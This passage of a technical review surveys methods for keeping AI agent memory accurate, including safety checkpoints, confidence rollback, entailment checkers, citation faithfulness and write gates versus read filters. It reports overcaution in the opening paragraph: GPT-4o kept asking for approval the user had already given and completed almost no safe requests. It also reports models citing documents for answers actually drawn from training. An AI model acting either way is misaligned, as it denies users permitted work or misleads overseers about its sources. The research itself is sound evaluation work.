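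In tests of seven models on 120 hazardous requests and 24 safe ones, the checkpoint blocked 87.5 to 90.8% of the hazardous requests and let 75.0 to 91.7% of the safe ones through. Putting the policy only in the prompt was much less dependable. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 safe requests with no policy and 22 with the checkpoint, but only 1 with the policy in its prompt, apparently because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given.

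Only 24 of the hazardous requests involved a fact that the agent couldn't confirm, so the test is weak evidence about stale memories in particular. The checkpoint's fixed rules would also treat the routine documents and the valuable parcel alike unless somebody added a rule to separate them, such as requiring confirmation above a certain price. But one such rule is much easier to write and inspect than a table listing the harm and probability of each error, and it may be enough for a small set of tools.

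### Answering without the memory

When an agent doubts a memory, it can sometimes ignore it and still do the task. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes TAG, a system released in April that works this way. The model first answers without any memory. TAG keeps that answer if the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its answer, is above a threshold. Otherwise, TAG retrieves some entries and the model tries again. TAG accepts the new answer only if the model's confidence has risen by a set amount and the answer passes simple checks, such as having the right format. Otherwise, it keeps the original. TAG also drops entries that repeatedly made answers worse during development.

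The memory entries in these tests were general rules and worked examples, not facts about a user. TAG raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 74.0% to 81.0% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 77.5% to 85.2% on another. On a third set, the gain of 1.3 points could be due to chance. Letting the model try again without memory made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from the second attempt alone.

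On the first set of problems, using memory every time gave 72.3% accuracy, lower than using no memory. A version of TAG in the same comparison reached 77.8%. TAG also improved a slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 3.5 and 6.3 points on the first two sets.

The case for rolling back was less clear when a larger model, Qwen3-8B, shopped in a simulated online store. A simpler method that retrieved memories up to twice per task and always used them improved the result in 31 of 900 runs and worsened it in 7. TAG improved the result in 14 runs and worsened it in none. A user would prefer TAG only if avoiding a worsened run mattered more than about 2.4 times as much as gaining an improved one.

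TAG suits memories that help with something the model can already do, such as arithmetic or navigating a website. It doesn't suit private facts nearly as well, because the model has no useful answer to roll back to.

A rise in confidence is also a poor test of whether a private fact is correct. If a user asked when their return flight was, the model's confidence would be low before it read the stored entry and high afterwards, so TAG would probably accept "June 7" even if the airline had moved the flight to June 9.

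## Checking the finished answer against its sources

Once the model has written an answer, software can check whether the retrieved entries support it. The sufficiency check tests only whether the entries could support some answer, so this later check can catch answers that misinterpret good evidence.

### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines attribution to identified sources. Roughly, a statement is attributable to a source if someone who has read the source would agree that "According to this source, [statement]." If a booking entry gives a return date but no time, "you fly back in the evening" is not attributable to it, even if the flight does leave in the evening.

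Automated checks usually test for entailment, and they count a claim as supported only if the source entails it. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. An entry that gives June 7 as the return date entails "you fly back on June 7", contradicts "you fly back on June 9" and is neutral on "you fly back in the evening".

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the assistant replies, "You fly back to JFK on June 7 and land at 6 p.m.", and cites an entry that gives only the airport and the date. The check has four steps:

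1. Split the answer into claims. Here there are three: the airport, the date and the landing time.
2. Find the passage cited for each claim.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.
4. Keep, repair or delete each claim, or withhold the whole answer.

The landing time fails, so the user receives "You fly back to JFK on June 7."

Splitting the answer matters because a judge that reads a long passage all at once can overlook one wrong detail. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) test a checker that their company sells. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of news articles, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. The checker was right about 15 summaries that the component model got wrong, and eight of those correct judgments depended on reading one sentence at a time.

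A claim can also lose its context when it is taken out of an answer. "The flight lands at 6 p.m." no longer identifies the flight, so an entry about the outbound flight might seem to support a claim about the return. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a checker rejects a claim about a man's view of government regulation because he took a different view of regulation in another field.

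The judge needs strict instructions about partial support. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells the judge to accept a claim only if the cited passages establish all of it, and not to fill gaps from its own knowledge. The judge also has to read the whole passage. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that checking only the beginning of each passage makes the rate of unsupported claims look several times higher than it is.

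When a claim fails the check, the system looks for another retrieved passage that supports it. One answer said that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage only mentioned that models train on sensitive data. Another passage described the attacks, so the system cited that passage instead and kept the sentence unchanged. In a second case, no passage supported the claim, so the system marked it for a person to review. Most of the claims it flagged were like the second, with no better source among the retrieved passages.

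### How accurate the checkers are

Developers can check an answer with a small model trained to judge entailment or with a prompted general model. The usual test of these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark with 29,320 test claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of how often a checker accepts supported claims and how often it rejects unsupported ones. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%.

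*HalluGuard* (2025) lists MiniCheck-7B, a trained entailment model, at 77.4%. By November 2026, the best published score for a single model was 79.5%, the same as Hobbs and Hinson's combination of three models. That is little progress given how much general models improved over the same period. Part of the reason may be that some labels are disputable, because people often disagree about borderline support.

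Models with similar scores can make quite different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared their three component models on a sample of 2,992 claims. Two are decision models, which output a verdict and a probability instead of text, and the third is a general model.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
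| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found the same pattern when they compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, and Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for Astra. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%. That difference matters more than the similar balanced accuracy when an agent uses the check to prevent confident errors.

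A trained entailment model can be stricter than a general one. On 208 scientific claims, Goo and colleagues found that one entailment model accepted only 25% of the supported claims and rejected 97% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, accepted 46% and rejected 92%, while a model trained to judge citations accepted 90% and rejected 54%. Yet all three were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. They differed mainly in their threshold for accepting a claim, which a developer can change if the checker provides a score.

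Published error rates are hard to compare because they depend on which checker is used. When Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same set of AI-written answers, the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Of the citations that one checker flagged, between 60 and 80% passed another.

A model judge can agree with people on most answers and still be consistently stricter when it disagrees. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a model judge labelled 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations as fully supported, partly supported or neither. The judge agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. In all 14 of its disagreements with an annotator, the judge gave the stricter label.

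A checker's catch rate also depends on how subtle the errors are. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of wrong citations when the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported in another dataset, where the cited passages were on topic. Errors in a memory store are likely to be the subtle kind, such as a landing time cited to an entry that is about the right flight but doesn't support that time.

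### What happens to 1,000 claims

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. The checker catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 1.2% of the claims that pass are unsupported, down from 5% before the check. But only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are correct. Most flags are false alarms because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones 19 to 1.

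A good checker can realistically reach these rates on favourable material. Decision model A kept 92.7% of supported claims and caught 78.9% of unsupported ones on RAGTruth, the part of LLM-AggreFact that most resembles answers from retrieved text. A checker with the general model's average rates from the earlier table would still catch 40 of the 50 unsupported claims, but it would also wrongly flag 193 supported ones, so only 17% of its flags would be right.

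Whether to delete flagged claims, like whether to answer at all, depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, deletion removes 95 supported claims to get rid of 40 unsupported ones. That is worthwhile if leaving in an unsupported claim does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as losing a supported one. An unsupported claim may also be true, which weakens the case for deletion. The agent can avoid some of this loss by searching again when a claim is flagged.

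The choice between deleting claims and withholding the answer matters much more for long answers. If errors occur independently, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Deleting the flagged claims lowers that chance to 18% but also removes an average of 1.9 supported claims. If the agent instead withholds any answer with a flagged claim, it withholds 94% of these answers, including 88% of those in which every claim was supported.

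A report with 100 claims would still contain one unsupported claim on average after deletion. Real errors tend to cluster, because misreading one entry can cause several unsupported claims, so more answers would contain no unsupported claims than these figures suggest. A memory agent usually gives much shorter answers. When the answer is a single claim, such as a return date, deleting the claim is the same as withholding the answer, and the agent would lose 10% of its supported answers.

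### Grounding benchmarks and research agents

Grounding benchmarks test whether models keep to a document they have been given. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), has 1,719 tasks with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Three judge models first rule out responses that don't properly address the request, because an evasive reply can still be fully grounded. They then check whether the document supports the remaining responses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) later kept the tasks but changed the judges, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

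Newer models do not reliably do better on such tests. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 results from a summarising test by the company Vectara, in which the latest models from four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Summary length could explain some of the difference, since a longer summary contains more claims that might fail the check.

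Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, have a harder task. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

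Their software may exaggerate the problem, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If the citation was meant for only the last sentence, the software would count the others as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on another benchmark.

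A citation can fail even when the model didn't invent the claim. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They distinguish four kinds of error, each of which suggests a different repair.

| Error | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| The agent's input doesn't support the claim | Delete the claim |
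| The claim relies on input that had no citation | Find the original source |
| The input had a citation, but the output has none | Restore the citation |
| The output cites only some of the sources it needs | Add the missing ones |

In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembled the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Deleting every claim that failed the check would therefore have removed a lot of material that the agent's notes supported. Telling this agent to avoid uncited information, and giving it original excerpts instead of rewritten notes, raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points.

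Memory systems pass information from conversation to stored entry to answer. If the summarising model drops the link to the conversation, a later check can't distinguish a fact that lost its citation from one that was invented.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

A document can support a claim without being its source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer from stored memory and then attach a document that supports it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The result looks exactly like an answer based on the document.

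Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can be moved from one source to another. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger article was still among its sources.

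Citations moved in this way for 9.1 to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of 12 to 57% for an older model, depending on where they planted the words. Three search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B to answer correctly did no better than the original model, which makes sense because their reward did not depend on citations.

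The planting test shows that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but it doesn't show that the answer came from training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Unused* by changing a fact throughout the retrieved passages. If the model still gives the original value, it must have used what it learned in training. When they changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still answered 1977 and cited three of the passages.

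Across six small models, 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could test came from parametric knowledge. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims that came from the passages. The share of claims from parametric knowledge depends on how believable the false value in the passage is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate.

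Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models could not identify the claims that came from parametric knowledge, and argue that no support check can. Their argument holds for ordinary passages, which agree with the model's stored knowledge. But their experiment doesn't demonstrate the argument, because the edited passages contradicted the model's answers, and a competent check should have detected the contradiction. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from parametric knowledge gave a value that appeared in the cited passage. The experiment instead shows a weakness in the small entailment models, which failed to detect a changed date.

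Unfaithful citations should be rarer for private facts than for a work project whose notes overlap with public knowledge. Suppose a project note gives a limit of 100 requests per minute, which is also the software's well-known default. The model might answer from parametric knowledge and cite the note. Nobody would notice until the project changed its limit and the model kept answering 100. The support check could then catch the error, because the answer would no longer match the note.

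### Errors that pass the check

An answer can match its source and still be false, because the stored entry itself may be false or out of date. In one test by Abbas and colleagues, a model read an edited passage and answered that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967. Its citation was correct and faithful, but the date was 40 years too early.

Goo and colleagues confirmed this limit by running their checker on medical studies labeled by whether the answer to the research question was yes or no. Its verdicts agreed with those labels barely more than chance. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, therefore has its judge give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does, so additional sources can't make up for a bad citation. A memory agent could do the same and check a claim against its source when the entry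 supports it but nothing else confirms it.

The check can also miss a contradiction in an entry the answer doesn't cite, such as a newer one that gives June 9, so the checker has to compare each claim with every retrieved entry.

A check against a conversation has to account for how certain the speaker was. Suppose a user says, "My sister thinks the airline moved my flight to June 9", and the memory entry reads, "The flight is now on June 9." *FACTWASH* (2026) tests for entries that turn hearsay into fact like this. A model judge, asked whether each entry would mislead a later reader, missed 14 of the 20 entries that a person had flagged. Its explanations show that it passed those entries because the core claim had survived. A better prompt might help, such as one that tells the judge to compare who made the claim and how sure they were.

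*Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) compares each entry with the single most relevant turn of the conversation. If the turn doesn't entail the entry, the software splits the entry into separate facts, and a model corrects or discards those that fail. But one turn may not be enough evidence. If a user confirms a booking with "yes, that one", the reply supports an entry only together with the assistant's previous message.

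A checker that shares the reader's weaknesses will repeat its mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 50 unsupported claims in the earlier example come from a misreading that the checker also makes, such as taking 7/6 for July 6 when the user meant June 7. If the checker misses all 20 and catches 80% of the other 30, it catches 24 instead of 40 and misses 26. Using the same model again as the checker would give the agent false confidence in those 26 claims.

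Checking an answer with a second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. When Jev and GPT-6 Astra disagreed about a claim, Jev was right 41 times and Astra 34 times, so each could correct some of the other's errors. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) added a judge from a second model family because models tend to favour text from their own family. Agreement between models can also be strong evidence. When both of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only a fifth of the claims.

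Checking with fixed rules avoids repeating a model's misreadings but introduces other errors. Hobbs and Hinson's checker includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the full test, this rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

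## Filtering what is stored compared with checking what is read

A read-side check has to catch a false entry every time a search returns it. A write gate tests each entry once, before the agent stores it, so later searches can't return an entry it rejected. This is an advantage only if the gate can tell good entries from bad ones when they arrive.

### Three ways to control what is stored

The simplest gates filter entries by where they came from. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, score each candidate on the reputation of its source, the kind of source (peer-reviewed or unverified, for example), and novelty, which is the distance from its embedding to that of the closest entry already in the store. The gate takes a weighted sum of these scores, with the most weight on reputation. Candidates that reach the threshold enter the store, and the rest go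 to an archive that ordinary searches skip. When a new entry updates an old one, the old one also moves to the archive and is linked to the new one, so the agent can still answer questions such as "When was I originally going to fly back?"

This gate needs no model calls because it doesn't check whether the claim is true. An email from the airline would pass, and a stranger's forum post probably wouldn't. But if the user was only comparing fares and the summarising model recorded a booking, the false entry would also pass because it comes from a trusted conversation.

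ConsistencyGate (Zhang and Li, 2026) compares each candidate entry with the text it came from. A model rates how strongly the text supports the entry five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate stores the entry if the average is at least 0.7. Suppose the text gives 2012 as the year Alice graduated, but the entry gives 2015. The wrong year is as novel and relevant as the right one and has the same source, so only a comparison with the text can reveal the error.

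CUPMEM, the system from Chao and colleagues, works on entries already in the store. It sorts them into ten areas of the user's life, such as health or transport, and into narrower slots within each area. When the user mentions a broken leg, the system files this under health. It then looks across areas for old entries the news might affect and finds the note about cycling to work under transport. The system uses a model to decide whether to keep the old entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. If the value is marked unknown, the agent already has a reason to decline when someone asks about it.

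GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% on the STALE benchmark with the conversation in its prompt and 68.0% with CUPMEM, but the writing step doesn't account for all of that gain. When a question arrives, CUPMEM also works out what the question assumes and checks those assumptions against the marks. Chao and colleagues report no version without this second check, so we can't tell how much each step contributes. The check seems to matter a good deal, because CUPMEM did much better on requests that assumed an old fact than on open requests, which state no assumption to check. It handled 78.0% of the former and 32.0% of the latter for changes to the same fact, and 75.0% and 43.0% for knock-on changes. The fixed list of slots also limits which facts the system can track.

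### Zahn and Chana's comparison

Zahn and Chana compared the two kinds of control by mixing true entries with false ones and asking a Claude model questions about them. Their read filter had a Claude model score each retrieved passage for relevance and correctness before the question was answered. They call this filter "Self-RAG", but it is a prompted general model, not the trained system of that name. The table gives the share of correct answers when the candidates included eight false entries for every true one.

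| Facts tested | No filter | Read filter | Write gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small synthetic set | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 72.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| Invented drug measurements | 32.0% | 80.2% | 96.6% |
| Claims from recent scientific papers | 45.2% | 83.2% | 93.6% |

Zahn and Chana treat the top row as their central finding. They argue that a reader can only choose among the entries the search returned, and at this ratio the false entries had crowded out the true one. The argument is sound, but the sudden drop is probably due in part to the number of passages returned, which is eight in the searches they describe. Six false versions of a fact leave room for the true one, and the read filter still scored 100% at that ratio. With eight false versions, there may be no room left. If that is what happened, the drop would have occurred at a higher ratio had the search returned a few more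 passages.

The synthetic result also comes from a single run at each ratio. With four false entries for each true one, the unfiltered system scored 16.7%, equivalent to one right answer in six, so the test may have had very few questions.

The Wikipedia test had 73 questions in each of three runs, so the gate's lead of 1.8 points amounts to about four answers out of 219. Claude already knew many of these facts, which made the false ones easy to spot. The drug measurements are a better guide to private memory, because the researchers generated them with a formula and no model could have learned them. On that test, with 100 questions in each of five runs, the gate led by 16.4 points, which is the strongest evidence in the paper for gates.

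Few personal stores contain eight false entries for every true one, though. With two false entries for every true one, the gate led by only 1.8 points on the drug measurements, and the read filter was slightly ahead on the recent papers (98.8% against 98.0%). Real stores may contain an even smaller share of false entries. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 entries that two memory systems had written from conversations and found no adequate support for about a fifth of them.

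### Source labels that track the truth

The synthetic set made the gate's task easier than it would be in practice, because true facts came from reputable, verified sources and false ones from disreputable, unverified sources. A gate that used only the source label scored 100%, while one that used only novelty scored 58%.

Zahn and Chana reply that removing the label in the Wikipedia test lowered accuracy by just 1.4 points. But the gate still had the reputation score, which can reveal the truth in the same way. In a more informative experiment, they made 5% of the verified sources wrong without changing their reputation, and the gate's accuracy fell from 98% to 78%. At 20%, it fell to 52%. These figures are rough because each of the five runs used only ten facts, but accuracy clearly fell as more of the verified sources were wrong.

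In a personal store, most entries come from the same few conversations, so reputation can hardly separate good entries from bad ones. Reputation should work better for an agent that collects facts from the open web.

### What accuracy leaves out

Like most benchmarks, these tests gave a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer. The read filter's 0% could therefore reflect either wrong answers or careful refusals.

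The drug measurements show how much this could matter. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, a refusal scores 0, and all the gate's failures were wrong answers. The gate then scores 96.6 − 3 × 3.4, or 86.4 points per 100 questions. The read filter scores 80.2 if all its failures were refusals and 20.8 if they were all wrong answers. The gate scores higher in both cases, but if the read filter's failures were all refusals, the gate would score lower once the penalty for a wrong answer rose above about 4.8 points.

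Zahn and Chana also tested the two controls together, with four false entries for every true one. On the synthetic set, adding the read filter to a gated store lowered accuracy from 100% to 93.8%, which they attribute to the filter rejecting true entries. On Wikipedia, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.2%. Both changes are too small to show whether adding the filter helps. The synthetic percentages are consistent with eight questions in each of two runs, which would make the drop one answer out of 16, and the Wikipedia gain is about three answers out of 219. If the system declined to answer the lost question rather than answering it wrongly, a cautious user would hardly object.

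### How often gates are wrong

On short invented texts where half of the candidates were false, ConsistencyGate reduced the false share to 1.2% without rejecting any true ones. It did much worse on real conversations with planted errors. The table converts the published rates for the main model, Qwen2.5-32B, into counts.

| Source of the conversations | True entries stored | False entries stored | False share of what was stored |
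|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Multi-Session Chat | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

On LoCoMo, the gate rejected 42% of the true facts. Zhang and Li explain that these facts were often implicit or spread over many turns, while the gate requires explicit support. The rejections didn't affect the answers because the researchers had already stored the true facts, but a real agent would have lost them. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, let through only 8 of the 50 false entries but still rejected 16 of the true ones.

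Like any test of grounding, this gate will also accept a wrong date if the user gave one.

Liu and Zhao tested gates on entries produced by real memory systems, with no planted errors. Of the 391 entries they could label, 313 had adequate support in the earlier conversation and 78 did not. They tried three models, each with three ways of checking. The gates stored between 59.0% and 89.7% of the unsupported entries and rejected between 2.6% and 16.3% of the supported ones. Even the gate that stored the fewest unsupported entries would have lowered their share of stored entries only from 19.9% to 13.5%.

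Many unsupported entries are slight exaggerations. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy and has a supportive social network. According to the stored entry, she is actively building the academy with that network's support. The academy and the network both come from the conversation, but nobody said that she had started building or that her network was helping.

Giving the gate more evidence made it reject fewer supported entries but store more unsupported ones. An entry's citations were often incomplete, and a search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of the entries that had seemed unsupported. With this added evidence, the Gemma model stored 95.5% of those entries instead of 58.0%. It also stored 76.9% of the entries that really were unsupported, up from 66.7%.

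Stricter checking can also backfire. Liu and Zhao asked the models to verify four more details of each supported entry, all true. Gemma then accepted 2.6% of the entries instead of 93.3%, and Llama accepted 35.5% instead of 97.4%. Qwen hardly changed. A longer checklist gives a model more chances to fail to confirm a detail, and here one such failure could be enough for it to reject the whole entry.

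Repetition is also a poor guide to truth. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) point out that five agents repeating a claim may all have copied the same outdated note. Their system, GovMem, groups observations that share a source, prompt or tool so that they don't count as separate votes. It then stores the claim, rejects it, or sends it to a person for review. The researchers compared GovMem with other policies on 120 candidate claims from their own project, 67 of which people had judged safe to store.

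| Policy | Unsafe share of what was stored | Safe candidates stored automatically | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct sources and check scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Review everything without independent support | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |

GovMem is very safe, but mostly because it sends the hard cases to people for review. The simple rule in the third row is just as safe, needs less reviewing and stores almost twice as many of the safe candidates. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this.

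Their results outside the project were worse. They picked 133 candidates from the records of other coding agents, including 72 that GovMem's policy would have stored and 11 that had passed a stricter check for signs of verification. Two human reviewers judged none of the 133 safe to store automatically. The supposed verification was often routine output from a testing tool. The sample deliberately favoured suspicious cases, and the reviewers gave the same label only 58.6% of the time before they resolved their differences. Even so, no candidate had both reviewers' approval.

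### What each control can't do

An agent can't use a true entry that its search misses, and the search is more likely to miss one when the store is full of junk. A gate on what is stored keeps the store small and runs before the user is waiting for an answer. It can also take far fewer model calls. Zahn and Chana's read filter needed nine calls per question, eight to judge the passages and one to answer, while their gated system needed one. The saving depends on the gate, though. If an assistant considers 100 candidate entries a week and answers ten questions, ConsistencyGate's five ratings per entry take 500 calls, while judging eight passages per question takes 80.

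A gate's main weakness is that it filters entries before anyone knows the question. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of this in four memory systems that keep summaries or extracted facts. On LoCoMo, 14.7% to 23.3% of questions failed because the store lacked evidence that was still in the full log. A gate's rejections add to these losses. A gate also can't reject an entry because of a change that hasn't happened yet, so GitHub's preference for checking Copilot's memories when agents read them makes sense.

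How well a system selects information may matter more than whether it does so before storing it or when reading it. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, gave models a log of permissions that people had granted, withdrawn and restored, and asked whether a service currently had permission to act. After 256 events, models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that read the whole log did about as well as guessing. A write-side filter, in which a model interpreted each line and ordinary code updated the current permissions, was right 80 to 89% of the time. But a system that kept the full log and picked out the lines relevant to each question did equally well in their main test.

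In both systems, rules specified exactly which events could affect a permission. Notes about a person's life have no such rules, so a developer can't be sure which old facts a new one affects. A developer who keeps the log can still correct a wrong guess.

### Using both

Using a gate and a read check together can let through fewer false entries than either would alone, but it also rejects more true ones. Suppose the gate lets through 10% of false entries and rejects 5% of true ones, while the read check misses 20% of the false entries that reach it and rejects 6% of the true ones. If their errors are independent, 2% of false entries survive both (0.1 × 0.2). So do 89.3% of true entries (0.95 × 0.94), which means the agent loses 10.7% of them.

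| Controls | True entries the agent can use | False entries the agent can use | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Read check only | 752 | 40 | 5.1% |
| Gate only | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Both | 714 | 4 | 0.6% |

Adding the read check to the gate removes 16 more false entries and about 46 more true ones. If each entry answers one question, the read check raises the total score only when a wrong answer loses more than about 2.9 points for every point a right answer earns. With a penalty of 3, the gain is very small. This may be why a read filter can lower accuracy in a store that is already clean, where most of the entries it could reject are true.

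The gate in this example is also far better than the ones Liu and Zhao tested. If the gate let through 59% of the false entries, the gate and the read check together would leave 11.8% of them, or about 24 of the 200. The read check would then be much easier to justify because it would remove many more false entries.

The case for the read check grows stronger over time. Suppose 50 of the 760 true entries in the gated store later go stale. The gate checks entries only when they are stored, so it can't catch these. Even if the read check catches 80% of them, 10 remain, which is more than the 4 false entries that originally survived both checks.

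An agent can recover some of the true entries that the gate rejects if the gate archives its rejections, as Zahn and Chana propose. The agent can then search the archive before it declines to answer. It should confirm anything it finds there with the user or the original source, because the archive also holds the 180 rejected false entries.

The writing step can make the read check easier, too. The memory system Mem0 normally leaves expired records out of its search results. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports no unsafe actions in 810 trials with this filter on and 341 (42.1%) with it off. With the filter off, a defence in the prompt still left unsafe actions in 36.0% of trials. Ordinary software can skip a marked record, but somebody has to mark it first. CUPMEM's "stale" and "unknown" marks could serve the same purpose for facts that nobody has formally withdrawn.

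### When both checks use the same model

The 2% figure holds only if the read check catches false entries that the gate missed as often as it catches any others. This is unlikely if the same model does both jobs, because it will probably miss the same false entries both times.

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates how correlated mistakes affect a series of checks. In one example, half of the answers are initially wrong and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, 8.3% of the answers that pass two of them are wrong. If the checks' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 13.3%. After ten checks, assuming independence would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000.

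The same correlation in the gate example changes the share of false entries that survive both checks to

$$0.1\times 0.2+0.3\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9\times 0.2\times 0.8}=0.056$$

That is 5.6% of the false entries instead of 2%, or about 11 of the 200 instead of 4. The read check removes only about 9 of the 20 that passed the gate. If it still rejects 46 true entries, it is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 5. In the worst case, the read check misses everything the gate missed, and the agent loses true entries for no benefit.

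Having the same model rate each entry more times doesn't solve this. When Zhang and Li increased the number of ratings per entry from one to ten on their invented texts, the share of Qwen's stored entries that were false fell only from 6.9% to 5.6%. Averaging reduces random variation between ratings, but it doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time.

Using a different model helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some wrong options are more tempting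 than others, which would also make people's mistakes agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

Han therefore recommends that the two checks use different sources of evidence as well as different models. The gate could compare a flight entry with the conversation, and the read check could compare it with the airline's current booking. Two different models that read only the conversation would still accept the wrong date if the user had misremembered it.
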